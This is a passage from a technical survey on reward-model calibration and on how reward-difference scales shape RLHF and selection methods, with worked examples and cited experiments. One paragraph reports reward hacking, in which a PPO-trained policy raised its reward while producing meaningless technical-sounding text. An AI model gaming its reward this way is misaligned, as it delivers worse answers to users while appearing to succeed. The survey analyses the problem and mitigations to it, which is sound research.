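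The paper compares the size of the mistakes made on RewardBench by the Llama model with learned thresholds and by a plain Bradley-Terry model. The plain model scored the worse answer higher in 433 pairs, by 3.827 on average and by as much as 20. The model with thresholds did so in 282 pairs, by 0.501 on average and never by more than about 2.5. The researchers conclude that their model makes far less severe mistakes and is better calibrated.

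The two margins are in raw reward units, which are unlikely to be comparable between the models. Dividing all of the plain model's scores by 7.6 would lower its average error margin to 0.50 without changing any ranking. Its scores were probably inflated, because training ran for eight epochs (passes through the data), and with one label per pair the differences keep growing as training continues. Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry models overfitted after one epoch on the same preferences, though they used a much larger language model.

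The model with thresholds, by contrast, was trained with a penalty on large thresholds, which limited its scores. The researchers added the penalty because scaling up all scores and thresholds together improves the fit once every training pair is in the right interval. Without it, the scores grew without limit in this model too. The smaller margins may therefore come from the penalty and have little to do with the grades.

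The raw comparison has some merit. Both losses assume logistic noise of the same size, so in principle both models' differences are in log-odds. A margin of 3.8 in favour of the wrong answer corresponds to 98% confidence, and a margin of 0.5 to 62%. The plain model's overconfidence would be a problem for a developer who uses the scores as they are, to predict choices or to train a policy with a fixed β. But dividing the plain model's scores by a constant could correct much of it. To show that graded labels make mistakes milder, the researchers would need to compare each model's error margins with its margins on correctly ordered pairs, or give the plain model a similar penalty.

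The drop from 433 errors to 282 doesn't depend on the units, so it is better evidence for the method. But 282 errors in 2,985 comparisons would mean 91% accuracy, while the paper's main results report 84.3% for the same kind of model. The benchmark averages over categories of different sizes, which could account for some of the gap, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

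## Testing whether differences predict choices

Developers can check the probability reading directly. If a reward model scores A 2.20 above B, about 90% of judges should choose A. A reward model is calibrated if such predictions come true at the predicted rate, so that judges pick the higher-scored answer in about 90% of the comparisons where σ(Δ) is 90%. (Some work on training policies uses "calibration" for something else, agreement about the ranks of answers within a prompt.)

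### Running the test

A developer can run the test in four steps:

1. Set aside pairs that played no part in training, and collect several judgments of each pair from the people whose choices the model should predict.
2. Compute σ(Δ) for every pair, with the higher-scored answer first, and group pairs with similar predictions.
3. In each group, compare the average prediction with the share of judgments that favoured the higher-scored answer.
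4. Average the gaps over all groups, weighting each group by its number of judgments.

The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (judgments in group / all judgments) × |observed share − average prediction|

The order of the answers matters in step 2. Preference datasets usually list the chosen answer first. If a developer keeps that order, the first answer wins 100% of the time in every group, even where the model gave it a 10% chance. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring reward models' uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders. Putting the higher-scored answer first gives the same ECE.

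Here is an example with invented counts. Ten people judge each of 200 pairs.

| Predicted share | Pairs | Judgments | For the higher-scored answer | Observed share | Prediction after halving Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 600 | 330 | 55% | 55% |
| 75% | 80 | 800 | 504 | 63% | 63% |
| 90% | 60 | 600 | 450 | 75% | 75% |

The ECE is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.108. The reward model is overconfident in every group, especially the one with the highest predicted probabilities. Halving every difference almost removes the error. For example, a prediction of 90% comes from Δ = 2.20. Halving Δ to 1.10 gives σ(1.10) = 75%, which matches how often the judges chose the higher-scoring response.

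### Rescaling the differences

The number that divides Δ is called the temperature, T. A developer finds it by minimizing the logistic loss of σ(Δ/T) on held-out judgments, changing only T. In the example, the best value is about 2, and if the judgments are independent, the data are compatible with values from about 1.8 to 2.3. Fitting T on the training pairs, where reward differences are usually larger, would give too small a value. The final check needs a third set of pairs, separate from those used for training and for fitting T.

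Platt scaling is slightly more general than temperature scaling because it fits two numbers, a and b, in σ(aΔ + b). For comparisons, b is usually set to zero, which leaves only a temperature. This is because swapping A and B changes Δ to −Δ and must change a 90% prediction to 10%, which works for every Δ only if b is zero. A nonzero b makes sense when judges favour whichever answer they see first.

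Dividing by T changes neither the order of the answers nor the ratios between differences, so it can't make a reward model more accurate. It only puts the differences back in units of log-odds. If the predictions are too high in some groups and too low in others, no single T will fit, and the link function may be wrong.

ECE is a poor guide on its own. Suppose we replace all the predictions in the example with the overall share of judgments for the higher-scored answer, which is 64.2%. The ECE is then exactly zero, although the predictions no longer distinguish an easy pair from a hard one. A proper score catches this. It is a score that forecasters can't improve, on average, by reporting anything other than the true probability. The logistic loss is one such score:

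| Predictions | ECE | Average logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.142 | 0.693 |
| Original | 0.108 | 0.682 |
| 64.2% for every pair | 0 | 0.652 |
| After halving Δ | 0.002 | 0.639 |

The original predictions are barely better than calling every pair a coin flip, even though the reward model's order contains useful information.

### What an average can hide

In the group with 90% predictions, judges chose the higher-scored answer 75% of the time. They may have split 75 to 25 on every pair, or they may have unanimously chosen the higher-scored answer in three-quarters of the pairs and unanimously rejected it in the rest. With one label per pair, the two cases look the same. Halving Δ lowers the prediction to 75%, which matches the group's overall rate in both cases, but in the second case that prediction is wrong for every pair.

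Collecting several judgments per pair can distinguish the two cases. Two people who judge the same pair agree 62.5% of the time in the first case (0.75² + 0.25²) and always in the second. The distinction matters because Zhang and colleagues found that reward models can be about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones, and such a model could still pass a test of averages.

How far we can trust the observed shares also depends on whether the judgments are independent. If all 600 judgments in the group are independent, the 75% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If judges of the same pair always agree, the 600 judgments give only as much information as 60 independent ones, and the standard error is 5.6 points. Small samples also raise ECE. With ten groups of 50 judgments and true rates around 75%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance alone.

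Even a perfect result does not show how strongly people prefer one response to another. People reject dangerous medical advice and spelling mistakes almost equally often, so a calibrated reward model's predictions would get worse if it learned to penalize the dangerous advice more.

### Benchmarks with a correct answer

Published tests often take their labels from a benchmark instead of from several people per pair. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, which offers four answers to each prompt, one of them correct. For four answers, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

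P(A is best) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D))

An answer that scores 2 above each of its three rivals has an 88% chance of beating any one of them and a 71% chance of being the best of the four. The formula in the paper's appendix divides the raw scores, which can give negative values, so the researchers presumably exponentiated the scores first, as they did for other models. They pooled the predictions for all four answers, sorted them into ten groups and calculated the ECE.

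Reward models with a lower ECE tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. Across the benchmark's categories, this correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting answers that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence predicts correctness less well in mathematics because one small slip can ruin an answer.

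Part of the link is simple arithmetic. Imagine a reward model with such large differences that it always gives its favourite answer nearly 100%, and suppose the favourite is correct on a share a of the prompts. Favourites make up a quarter of the predictions and miss by 1 − a. The other three answers get 0% but are each correct (1 − a)/3 of the time. So

ECE = ¼(1 − a) + ¾ · (1 − a)/3 = (1 − a)/2

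For very confident models, the ECE is half the error rate. The paper doesn't describe rescaling the rewards before measuring ECE, so a reward model that ranks answers well but scores them on too large a scale would get a poor ECE. Dividing its rewards by a temperature might fix this.

The labels also change what the test measures. Suppose 70% of annotators pick the correct answer and 30% fall for a plausible mistake. A reward model that forecasts people's choices should predict 70%, while one that forecasts the benchmark's label should predict close to 100%, so no reward model can be calibrated for both. A low ECE on RewardBench 2 is evidence that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but not that σ(Δ) matches the share of people who would choose an answer.

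Thies and colleagues also found a problem that may affect reward models in general. They used people's rankings of films and of German political parties to train a separate classifier for each pair of items, and these classifiers were well calibrated. They then converted the classifiers' predictions into one score per item, chosen so that the Bradley-Terry formula would reproduce the predictions as closely as possible, and the calibration became poor. An ordinary reward model has the same restriction, since it gives each output a single score.

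Reward differences that are calibrated on pairs may not be calibrated when people choose among several outputs. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, and C is a paraphrase of B. Equal scores correctly predict 50% for every pair. For a choice among all three, equal scores predict 33% each, but half the people still prefer A, so the true shares are closer to 50% for A and 25% each for B and C.

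### Error ranges around a prediction

A prediction of 70% can mean that the reward model was trained on many similar pairs and people split about 70/30 on them, or that it was trained on few such pairs and the estimate is unreliable. *RewardUQ* compares four methods for distinguishing these cases by adding an error range to each score. Three use several versions of the reward model and measure how far their scores spread. The fourth calculates the spread from a Bayesian formula. If Δ is 0.85 and each score could be off by 0.6, the true difference is between −0.35 and 2.05, and the choice probability is between 41% and 89%.

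The free constant in reward scores can make these ranges misleadingly wide. If one version scores A and B at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 0 and −1, both give the same Δ, but their scores for A differ by 5, which looks like high uncertainty. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its ensembles with a penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero.

The researchers trained reward models on three preference datasets, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. Most had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.10. The sample favors well-calibrated models, because the researchers had required an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs when choosing the training settings. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%.

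The error ranges also did well, but their test counts only observed shares that fall outside the range, so a range from 0% to 100% would pass with no error. The researchers therefore also ranked the methods by how often they were confidently right and confidently wrong. No method was consistently best. The language model's size and whether it had already been trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method.

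### Predictions for a new policy

A calibration test only covers outputs like the ones in it, and training a policy changes the outputs. Suppose a reward model overrates answers with emojis by 1 unit. If 2% of the old outputs contain emojis, the mistake hardly affects the ECE. But a policy trained on these scores will learn to use emojis. When one of its new answers with emojis is as good as an old one without them, the reward model will predict that 73% of judges prefer the new answer, when the correct figure is 50%.

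Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported an early calibration test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, which calls for a temperature below 1. The researchers concluded that the predicted probabilities could be trusted, at least on the kind of data used in training. They also experimented with updating the reward models and policies about once a week using fresh human feedback. A developer who updates this way can repeat the calibration test each time on outputs from the current policy.

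More recent evidence from *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem is real. The paper used five reward models to score answers from many language models and compared the scores with the language models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. Average scores mostly rose with Elo, but some language models scored far above their rating. These had all been trained with preference optimization, so the reward models overrated the kind of output that preference training produces.

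Zhu and colleagues measured the gap by averaging σ(Δ) over many prompts for two language models and comparing the result with the win rate that the models' Elo ratings imply. The mismatch was largest for a small Gemma model trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO, against GPT-4o-mini. On a scale where 0 means agreement, it was 0.64 for the Skywork reward model, 0.51 to 0.55 for three others and 0.16 for the fifth. For two language models with equal Elo ratings, a mismatch of 0.64 would mean that the reward model predicts a win rate of 82% or 18% instead of 50%.

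A temperature would also move predictions toward 50% for language models that the reward model scores fairly, so Zhu and colleagues instead add an offset to all scores of the overrated language model, chosen so that the average of σ(Δ) matches the Elo win rate. They then relabel about 20,000 pairs with the corrected scores and train the reward model on them. Skywork's accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, compared with 70.0% after training on the same pairs without the offset. For the other four reward models, the gains over the same control were 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0 points. The corrected Skywork model also predicted win rates closer to the Elo ratings, including for two language models not used in the correction.

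The gains are modest, and the correction is crude. It uses one offset for each pair of language models, which corrects the average but may not improve predictions for individual prompts. The mismatch ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions, so a single offset will be too large for some prompts and too small for others. Using separate offsets for six categories raised accuracy further, from 71.4% to 72.3%.

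The offset also penalizes everything typical of the overrated model, whether or not people like it. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones. Afterwards, they appeared 0.6 times as often. That may be an overcorrection, but we can't determine this from win rates alone.

### Comparing differences from two sources

A second test compares two sources of rewards and needs no new judgments. If both sources measure the same thing, they should give the same reward differences for the same pairs. Two natural sources to compare are an external reward model and the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that their reward differences should be identical after perfect training, as the DPO formula in the first section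 implies.

In practice, implicit and external reward differences can be far apart. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 random pairs from a dataset, then computed its implicit differences for the whole dataset. They scored the same pairs with Skywork, an external reward model. The two sets of differences were only weakly correlated on all the datasets they examined. Some pairs had a large positive implicit difference but a strongly negative external one, and vice versa. They show this in scatter plots and give no correlation coefficient.

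If two sources estimate the same true difference with independent errors, the correlation between them is the product of each one's correlation with the truth. Two equally good sources that correlate at 0.2 would each have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the truth. If they share some errors, that figure is lower. Shared errors can also make inaccurate sources agree, so a strong correlation doesn't prove accuracy. Deng and colleagues found that implicit differences from a model with 1 billion parameters correlated strongly with those from the 3-billion model, but both are Llama models with similar training and may well make the same mistakes.

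The sources may also have different targets, since the small Llama model was trained on the dataset's own labels and Skywork on other preference data. To test which differences were more useful, Deng and colleagues trained policies on 2,000 pairs selected in various ways and used GPT-4 as the judge. The "most negative" pairs are those where the source scored the dataset's rejected answer furthest above the chosen one.

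| Training pairs | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, Anthropic's chat data | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external differences | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest implicit differences | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Most negative external differences | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Most negative implicit differences | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both sources combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

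The external reward differences helped with summaries but not with Anthropic's chat data, and the implicit ones did the opposite. When either kind of difference strongly contradicted the dataset's labels, those labels were usually bad to train on.

Deng and colleagues combine the sources by multiplying odds. If two independent sources each give A a 70% chance, the combined chance is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84%. If one gives 70% and the other 30%, it is 50%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so if the differences were calibrated, one could just add the two Δs. The paper instead converts differences to probabilities with a straight line between a lower limit of −2 and an upper limit set from the data. With an upper limit of 6, a difference of zero becomes 25%. The resulting probabilities are good enough for picking training pairs, but they aren't forecasts of anyone's choices.

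Huang and colleagues describe another kind of conflict, between two rules for choosing training pairs. Earlier work had found that training goes better on pairs with large external differences, and also on pairs with small implicit ones. These rules conflict when both differences are large, although both rewards are higher for the same answer. A large external difference means there is a lot to learn from the pair, and a large implicit difference means the policy has already learned it. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract the size of the implicit difference from the size of the external one and train on the pairs with the highest results.

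The two sources contradict each other on one pair. The reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the signed differences gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so this mislabelled pair would look like excellent training data. Subtracting their absolute values gives 0.7, which is below average.

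DPO's implicit reward is zero for every output before training, when the policy and the reference model are still identical. Huang and colleagues instead used SimPO's version, which is β times the log-probability of an answer divided by its length. For an untrained policy, this mostly measures how natural the wording is to the language model, so the implicit differences are not quite the ones that should match the external reward. The subtraction also depends on β, which the developer has to tune to put the two differences on a comparable scale.

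Disagreement between sources does not refute the probability reading. One reward model might score only length and another only factual accuracy, and both could be calibrated even if their differences were unrelated. When either model gave a response a 70% chance of being preferred, that response would be preferred about 70% of the time. A model that used both length and accuracy would predict better than either. Disagreement is a bigger problem for the strength reading. If one source makes the first of two improvements twice as valuable as the second and the other makes it half as valuable, at most one of them can be right about the same people. Rescaling can't reconcile them, because multiplying all of a source's differences by a positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. On pairs like the one with 6.2 and −5.5, the sources give opposite orders, so at least one of them also fails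 under the order reading.

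## Using differences to train a policy or select outputs

Developers use reward models in two main ways. They can have the policy write several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection), or they can train the policy to produce high-scoring answers. Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, but most kinds of training also depend on the size of the differences between them.

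### What each procedure needs

Comparing two policies by their average reward over several prompts depends on the sizes of the reward differences as well as the order of the rewards. Suppose a new policy scores 3 higher than the old one on one prompt and 1 lower on each of two others. The average difference is 0.33, so the new policy looks better. If an order-preserving change to the scores shrinks the gain to 1.5 and leaves the losses unchanged, the average difference becomes −0.17 and the old policy looks better.

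Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, preserves the relative sizes of score differences but not their overall scale. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying all the scores for a prompt by 100 therefore has no effect. But if three answers score 0, 1 and 10, the best answer's lead over the second is still nine times the second's lead over the third after this normalization.

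| Procedure | What it uses | What can change without affecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n on one prompt | Order within the prompt | Anything that preserves the order |
| Normalizing within a group | Ratios of differences within each prompt | A constant and a unit for each prompt |
| Comparing two policies by mean reward | Ratios of differences, also across prompts | A constant for each prompt and one shared unit |
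| KL-penalized training with a fixed β | Differences | A constant for each prompt |

Best-of-n also depends on more than how each model ranks the answers when the developer adds up scores from several reward models. Doubling one model's scores leaves its ranking unchanged but can change which answer has the highest total.

### β and the unit of reward

As the first section showed, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(Δ/β). For a 70/30 preference, that factor is 2.3 at β = 1 and about 4,800 at β = 0.1, so the same preference data can lead to either a mild shift towards A or a policy that almost never writes B.

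Only the ratio Δ/β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The overconfident reward model from the previous section produced differences twice as large as they should have been, so training on its raw scores with β = 0.2 gives the same policy as training on the corrected scores with β = 0.1. A developer who tunes β until the outputs look good will correct for the wrong scale without noticing.

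A single β can't correct for a reward scale that varies between prompts. If reward differences are twice as large for poems as for code, even when the preferences are equally clear, the policy will move further from the reference model on poems, as if β were half as large there.

### Mean reward and win rate

One policy can have a larger mean reward gain over a baseline than another and still be preferred to the baseline less often. Suppose policy X's answers score 4 higher than the baseline's half the time and 1 lower otherwise, while policy Y's answers always score 1.2 higher. X has the larger mean gain, 1.5 against 1.2. But judges prefer X's answers to the baseline's only 63% of the time, the average of σ(4) = 98% and σ(−1) = 27%, while they prefer Y's answers 77% of the time.

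The Bradley-Terry model holds exactly in this example, so poor fit doesn't cause the conflict. Once an answer wins 98% of its comparisons, raising its score can add at most two percentage points to its win rate. If reward differences measure strength of preference, X is the better policy because its large gains outweigh its small losses. A developer who wants as many people as possible to prefer the new answers should choose Y.

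Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three outputs whose rewards are 0, ln 9 = 2.20 and ln 2 = 0.69. A policy that is free to choose should always produce the second output, which has the highest reward and beats both of the others. But suppose the policy must produce the first output exactly twice as often as the second. It can mix these two, for a mean reward of 2.20/3 = 0.73, or always produce the third, for a mean of 0.69. Mean reward favours the mixture. Yet the third output beats the first in 2/3 of comparisons and the second in 2/11, so it beats the mixture in

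2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99

of comparisons, or 50.5%. The majority is tiny, but it favours the policy with the lower mean reward. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty can act as such a constraint. If the reference model produces the first output twice as often as the second and the penalty makes it expensive to change that ratio, the trained policy faces nearly the same choice.

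*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) uses one formula for both maximizing mean reward and winning pairwise comparisons. It assigns each pair of outcomes a margin M(a, b), which changes sign when a and b are swapped, and looks for a policy whose average margin against every rival policy is at least zero. If M is the reward difference r(a) − r(b), that policy has the highest mean reward. If M is the choice probability minus one half, the policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival.

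Unlike reward differences, probability margins do not add up along a chain of comparisons. If 75% of people choose A over B and 75% choose B over C, each margin is 0.25. Adding them gives 0.5, which would mean that 100% choose A over C, but Bradley-Terry predicts 90%. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe the margin as the amount of utility someone would trade to get one outcome instead of the other. Applied to probability margins, this strength reading would make every preference shared by 75% of people equally valuable.

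### Raw differences and large errors

Standard RLHF maximizes the raw reward, so it relies on the strength reading. Developers should want to maximize raw reward if reward differences measure value, but if the differences are only log-odds, training puts the most weight on winning comparisons that are already nearly unanimous.

Raw differences also give a lot of influence to a few large errors. Suppose a policy's reward falls by 0.1 on each of 99 prompts, and the reward model overrates its answer to one other prompt by 20. Its mean reward rises by 0.10, but its predicted win rate against the old policy is 48%, because an error on one prompt can add at most one win, however large the error is.

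Within a prompt, the exponential in the best policy makes the problem worse. For example, the reference model might produce a bad output once in 1,000 attempts. With β = 1, the best policy produces that output 13% of the time if its score is 5 higher than every other output's, and 96% of the time if its score is 10 higher.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on raw rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward kept rising while the answers got worse. When a user asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, the policy replied with a meaningless string of technical-sounding words. After the policy had trained on each prompt once, a judge model almost never preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's.

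### Using the choice probability as the reward

Fu and colleagues propose a method called Preference as Reward, which replaces the raw score with a forecast of people's choices. The reference model writes one or more answers to the same prompt, and the policy's reward for its own answer is the average of

σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref the score of a reference answer. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer. Subtracting r_ref removes the prompt's free constant, and the reward can't exceed 1 however large an error in r is. Maximizing it means maximizing the predicted win rate against the reference model, which is also IPO's goal.

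They compared it with other ways of changing the reward. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3, as judge, preferred each trained policy's answers to the starting model's, corrected for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus its running mean, divided by its running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
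| ln σ(r − r_ref) | 47.6% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

This supports the probability reading less strongly than it first appears to, because the method in the third row performs nearly as well and only subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range. Apart from small updates to those two numbers, that method preserves all the ratios between differences, so it still uses the strength reading, but in a smaller unit. Since a smaller unit is equivalent to a larger β, much of the improvement over the raw score may come from a stronger KL penalty.

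The sigmoid also shrinks every reward difference to at most a quarter of its size, because its slope is never more than 1/4. Yet all the methods in the table used the same KL weight of 0.005. In a separate test with raw scores, Fu and colleagues found that raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. A fair comparison would tune the weight separately for each method.

One result does favour a curve that levels off. When the researchers trained for a second pass, the win rate fell for the policy with rewards from 0 to 1 but stayed high for the policy trained on probabilities. This fits their calibration finding that the predicted preference for the policy tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 80%, but less closely above that. Past that point, pushing predictions higher no longer reliably improved the answers.

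The gains also depended on the algorithm. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. GRPO has no critic, and the benefit was smaller with it. With GRPO, a Llama model's final win rate was about 62% with the probability reward and 52% with raw scores, but a Qwen model did slightly better with raw scores, 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that their method helps mainly by keeping the critic stable. A bounded reward would do that even if it predicted people's choices poorly.

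Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons from one of the runs. One preferred the policy's answers 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the 68.5% from GPT-5-nano, the judge model in that experiment. On individual comparisons, each researcher agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75% of the time, and they agreed with each other 78% of the time. This is some reassurance about the judge, although the sample is small.

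If the reward model is overconfident, tuning β no longer fixes the problem. Suppose all the differences are twice as large as they should be. An improvement from a 50% to a 75% chance of winning should increase the reward by 0.25, but it increases it by 0.40 because the model's estimate rises from 50% to 90%. An improvement from 75% to 90% should increase the reward by 0.15, but it increases it by only 0.09 because the estimate rises from 90% to 99%. The first improvement now counts 4.5 times as much as the second instead of 1.7 times, and no single multiplier corrects both. A developer who uses this method should therefore check the reward model's calibration first.

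### Aiming for outputs that are good on every count

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a different reward from the probability reading. They want a policy that writes like the reference model, except that its outputs are good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output y, given that it is good, is proportional to

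π_ref(y) · P(y is good)

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β) for whatever reward u the developer uses. With β = 1, the two expressions match if

u(y) = ln P(y is good)

and a smaller β simply raises P to a higher power. It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call an output good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference output for the same prompt. Under Bradley-Terry, that makes the reward ln σ(r − r_ref).

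Their example compares an output that beats the reference output 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second output over the first by about 10. Training on the logarithm of the win probability multiplies them by 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to be accurate enough to tell such outputs apart, so the smaller factor seems much more sensible.

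The next table shows how much reward an output gains when its raw score rises by 1.

| Starting point | Raw score | σ(r − r_ref) | ln σ(r − r_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 below the reference output | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Equal to it | 1 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 3 above it | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Both transformations increase only slightly when an output that is already much better than the reference improves further. When a terrible output becomes merely bad, the probability also increases only slightly, because both versions lose nearly every comparison with the reference, but its logarithm increases by almost as much as the reward does.

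The logarithm is also useful for combining reward models. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another harmlessness. The first answer has a 90% chance of being good on each count. The second has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both answers, so the second answer's harmlessness makes up for its lack of helpfulness. The log-probabilities add up to

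ln 0.90 + ln 0.90 = ln 0.81 and ln 0.45 + ln 0.99 = ln 0.45

Training with β = 1 therefore multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by 0.81/0.45 = 1.8. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, but the product is the chance that an answer is good on both counts only if the two judgments of that answer are independent. If they are related, the first answer's chance of being good on both counts could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

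Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, the reference value was the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores for the prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". They trained with many different KL weights and compared policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. The log-probability reward did better than the raw score at every distance, when measured by either a larger reward model or a prompted language model. A change of unit can't produce this result, so it is better evidence for a levelling-off reward than the single-weight comparison by Fu and colleagues.

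The method also reduced two habits that raw rewards encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Combining the two rewards helped even in best-of-n selection, which involves no training, so the advantage there must come from how the scores add up.

These experiments show that diminishing returns are useful, but not that σ is the right curve. Fu and colleagues tried several similar curves with different slopes, and subtracting the reference score first mattered most. How quickly the reward should level off remains an open question. If choice probability were the right reward, the curve with the reward model's own slope should work best.

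Neither transformation can tell a spelling mistake from dangerous advice. If equally many judges reject both answers, both get the same low reward.

### Keeping only ranks

A developer who trusts only the order of the scores can train on ranks instead. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) samples 100 answers from the reference model for each prompt. A new answer's reward is the share of these that it outscores, with ties counting half. An answer that beats 90 and loses to 10 gets 0.9, whether it beats the closest of the 90 by 0.01 or by 10. Any increasing transformation of the reward model's scores leaves these ranks unchanged.

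The reward in *InfAlign* looks similar to Preference as Reward, but it treats narrow and clear wins alike. Suppose 70% of judges would prefer A to each reference answer. Preference as Reward gives A a reward of 0.70, and *InfAlign* gives it 1. If only 51% preferred A, its reward would fall to 0.51 under Preference as Reward but stay at 1 under *InfAlign*. The "win rate" in *InfAlign* is how often the reward model scores an answer higher than a reference answer, which can be very different from the share of people who prefer it.

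Replacing rewards with ranks doesn't make the size of differences irrelevant, because the KL-penalized objective still uses numerical rewards. If ranks are scaled from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a top-ranked answer over a median one by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. It does this for every prompt, even when the reference model's answers are all about equally good. The developer has to choose the spacing between ranks, which takes the place of the spacing between rewards.

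Balashankar and colleagues choose the spacing according to how the policy will be used. If users will see the best of N answers, the chance that the final answer has rank u is proportional to

N · u^(N−1)

With N = 4, selection makes a top-ranked answer four times as common as before and a median answer half as common. A few excellent answers are therefore worth more than many decent ones, and the researchers use a reward of e^(10u), which is 148 times as large for the top rank as for the median. To defend against attackers who retry until they get a harmful answer, they use −e^(−10u), which mainly penalizes the lowest ranks.

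In experiments with PaLM 2 models, this raised the best-of-4 win rate over the best competing method by up to 3 percentage points for helpfulness and 8 for summaries. It also improved resistance to repeated attacks by up to 5 points. The researchers varied β and compared policies at equal distances from the reference model, so the unit of reward doesn't explain the gains. The judge was a larger reward model whose judgments match human preferences about 77% of the time. The tests show that ranks work well for winning comparisons, but we can't tell from a win rate whether the discarded differences contained information about value.

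*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) changes GRPO so that it uses only the order of the rewards. It replaces the normalized scores with evenly spaced numbers, from 2 for the best answer in a group to −2 for the worst. Here is an example with five answers.

| Raw score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.60 | −0.53 | −0.47 | −0.40 | 2.00 |
| GOPO | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

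GRPO makes the top answer more likely and the other four less likely. GOPO also makes the second-best answer more likely, although it is barely better than the worst. This is useful if the reward model has overrated the top answer. But if the top answer really is that much better than the rest, much of GOPO's update is based on differences that hardly matter.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on summarization and chat, with GPT-5 as the judge. At the end of training, GOPO's answers beat GRPO's in an average of 54% of comparisons, ranging from 49% to 59% depending on the model, task and sampling temperature. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

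They attribute this to discarding unreliable differences, but GOPO also takes larger steps. Their own theorem says that the random part of its gradient is larger, by a factor in its mean square of

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

where G is the group size. With eight answers per group, as in the experiments, the factor is 1.7. GOPO's rewards are about 1.3 times as large as GRPO's, which also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, and the paper reports that the policy moves away from the reference model faster. A comparison after equal numbers of steps therefore can't separate the benefit of ranks from the benefit of moving faster. Multiplying GRPO's normalized scores by 1.3 would be a simple check.

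### Treating small differences as ties

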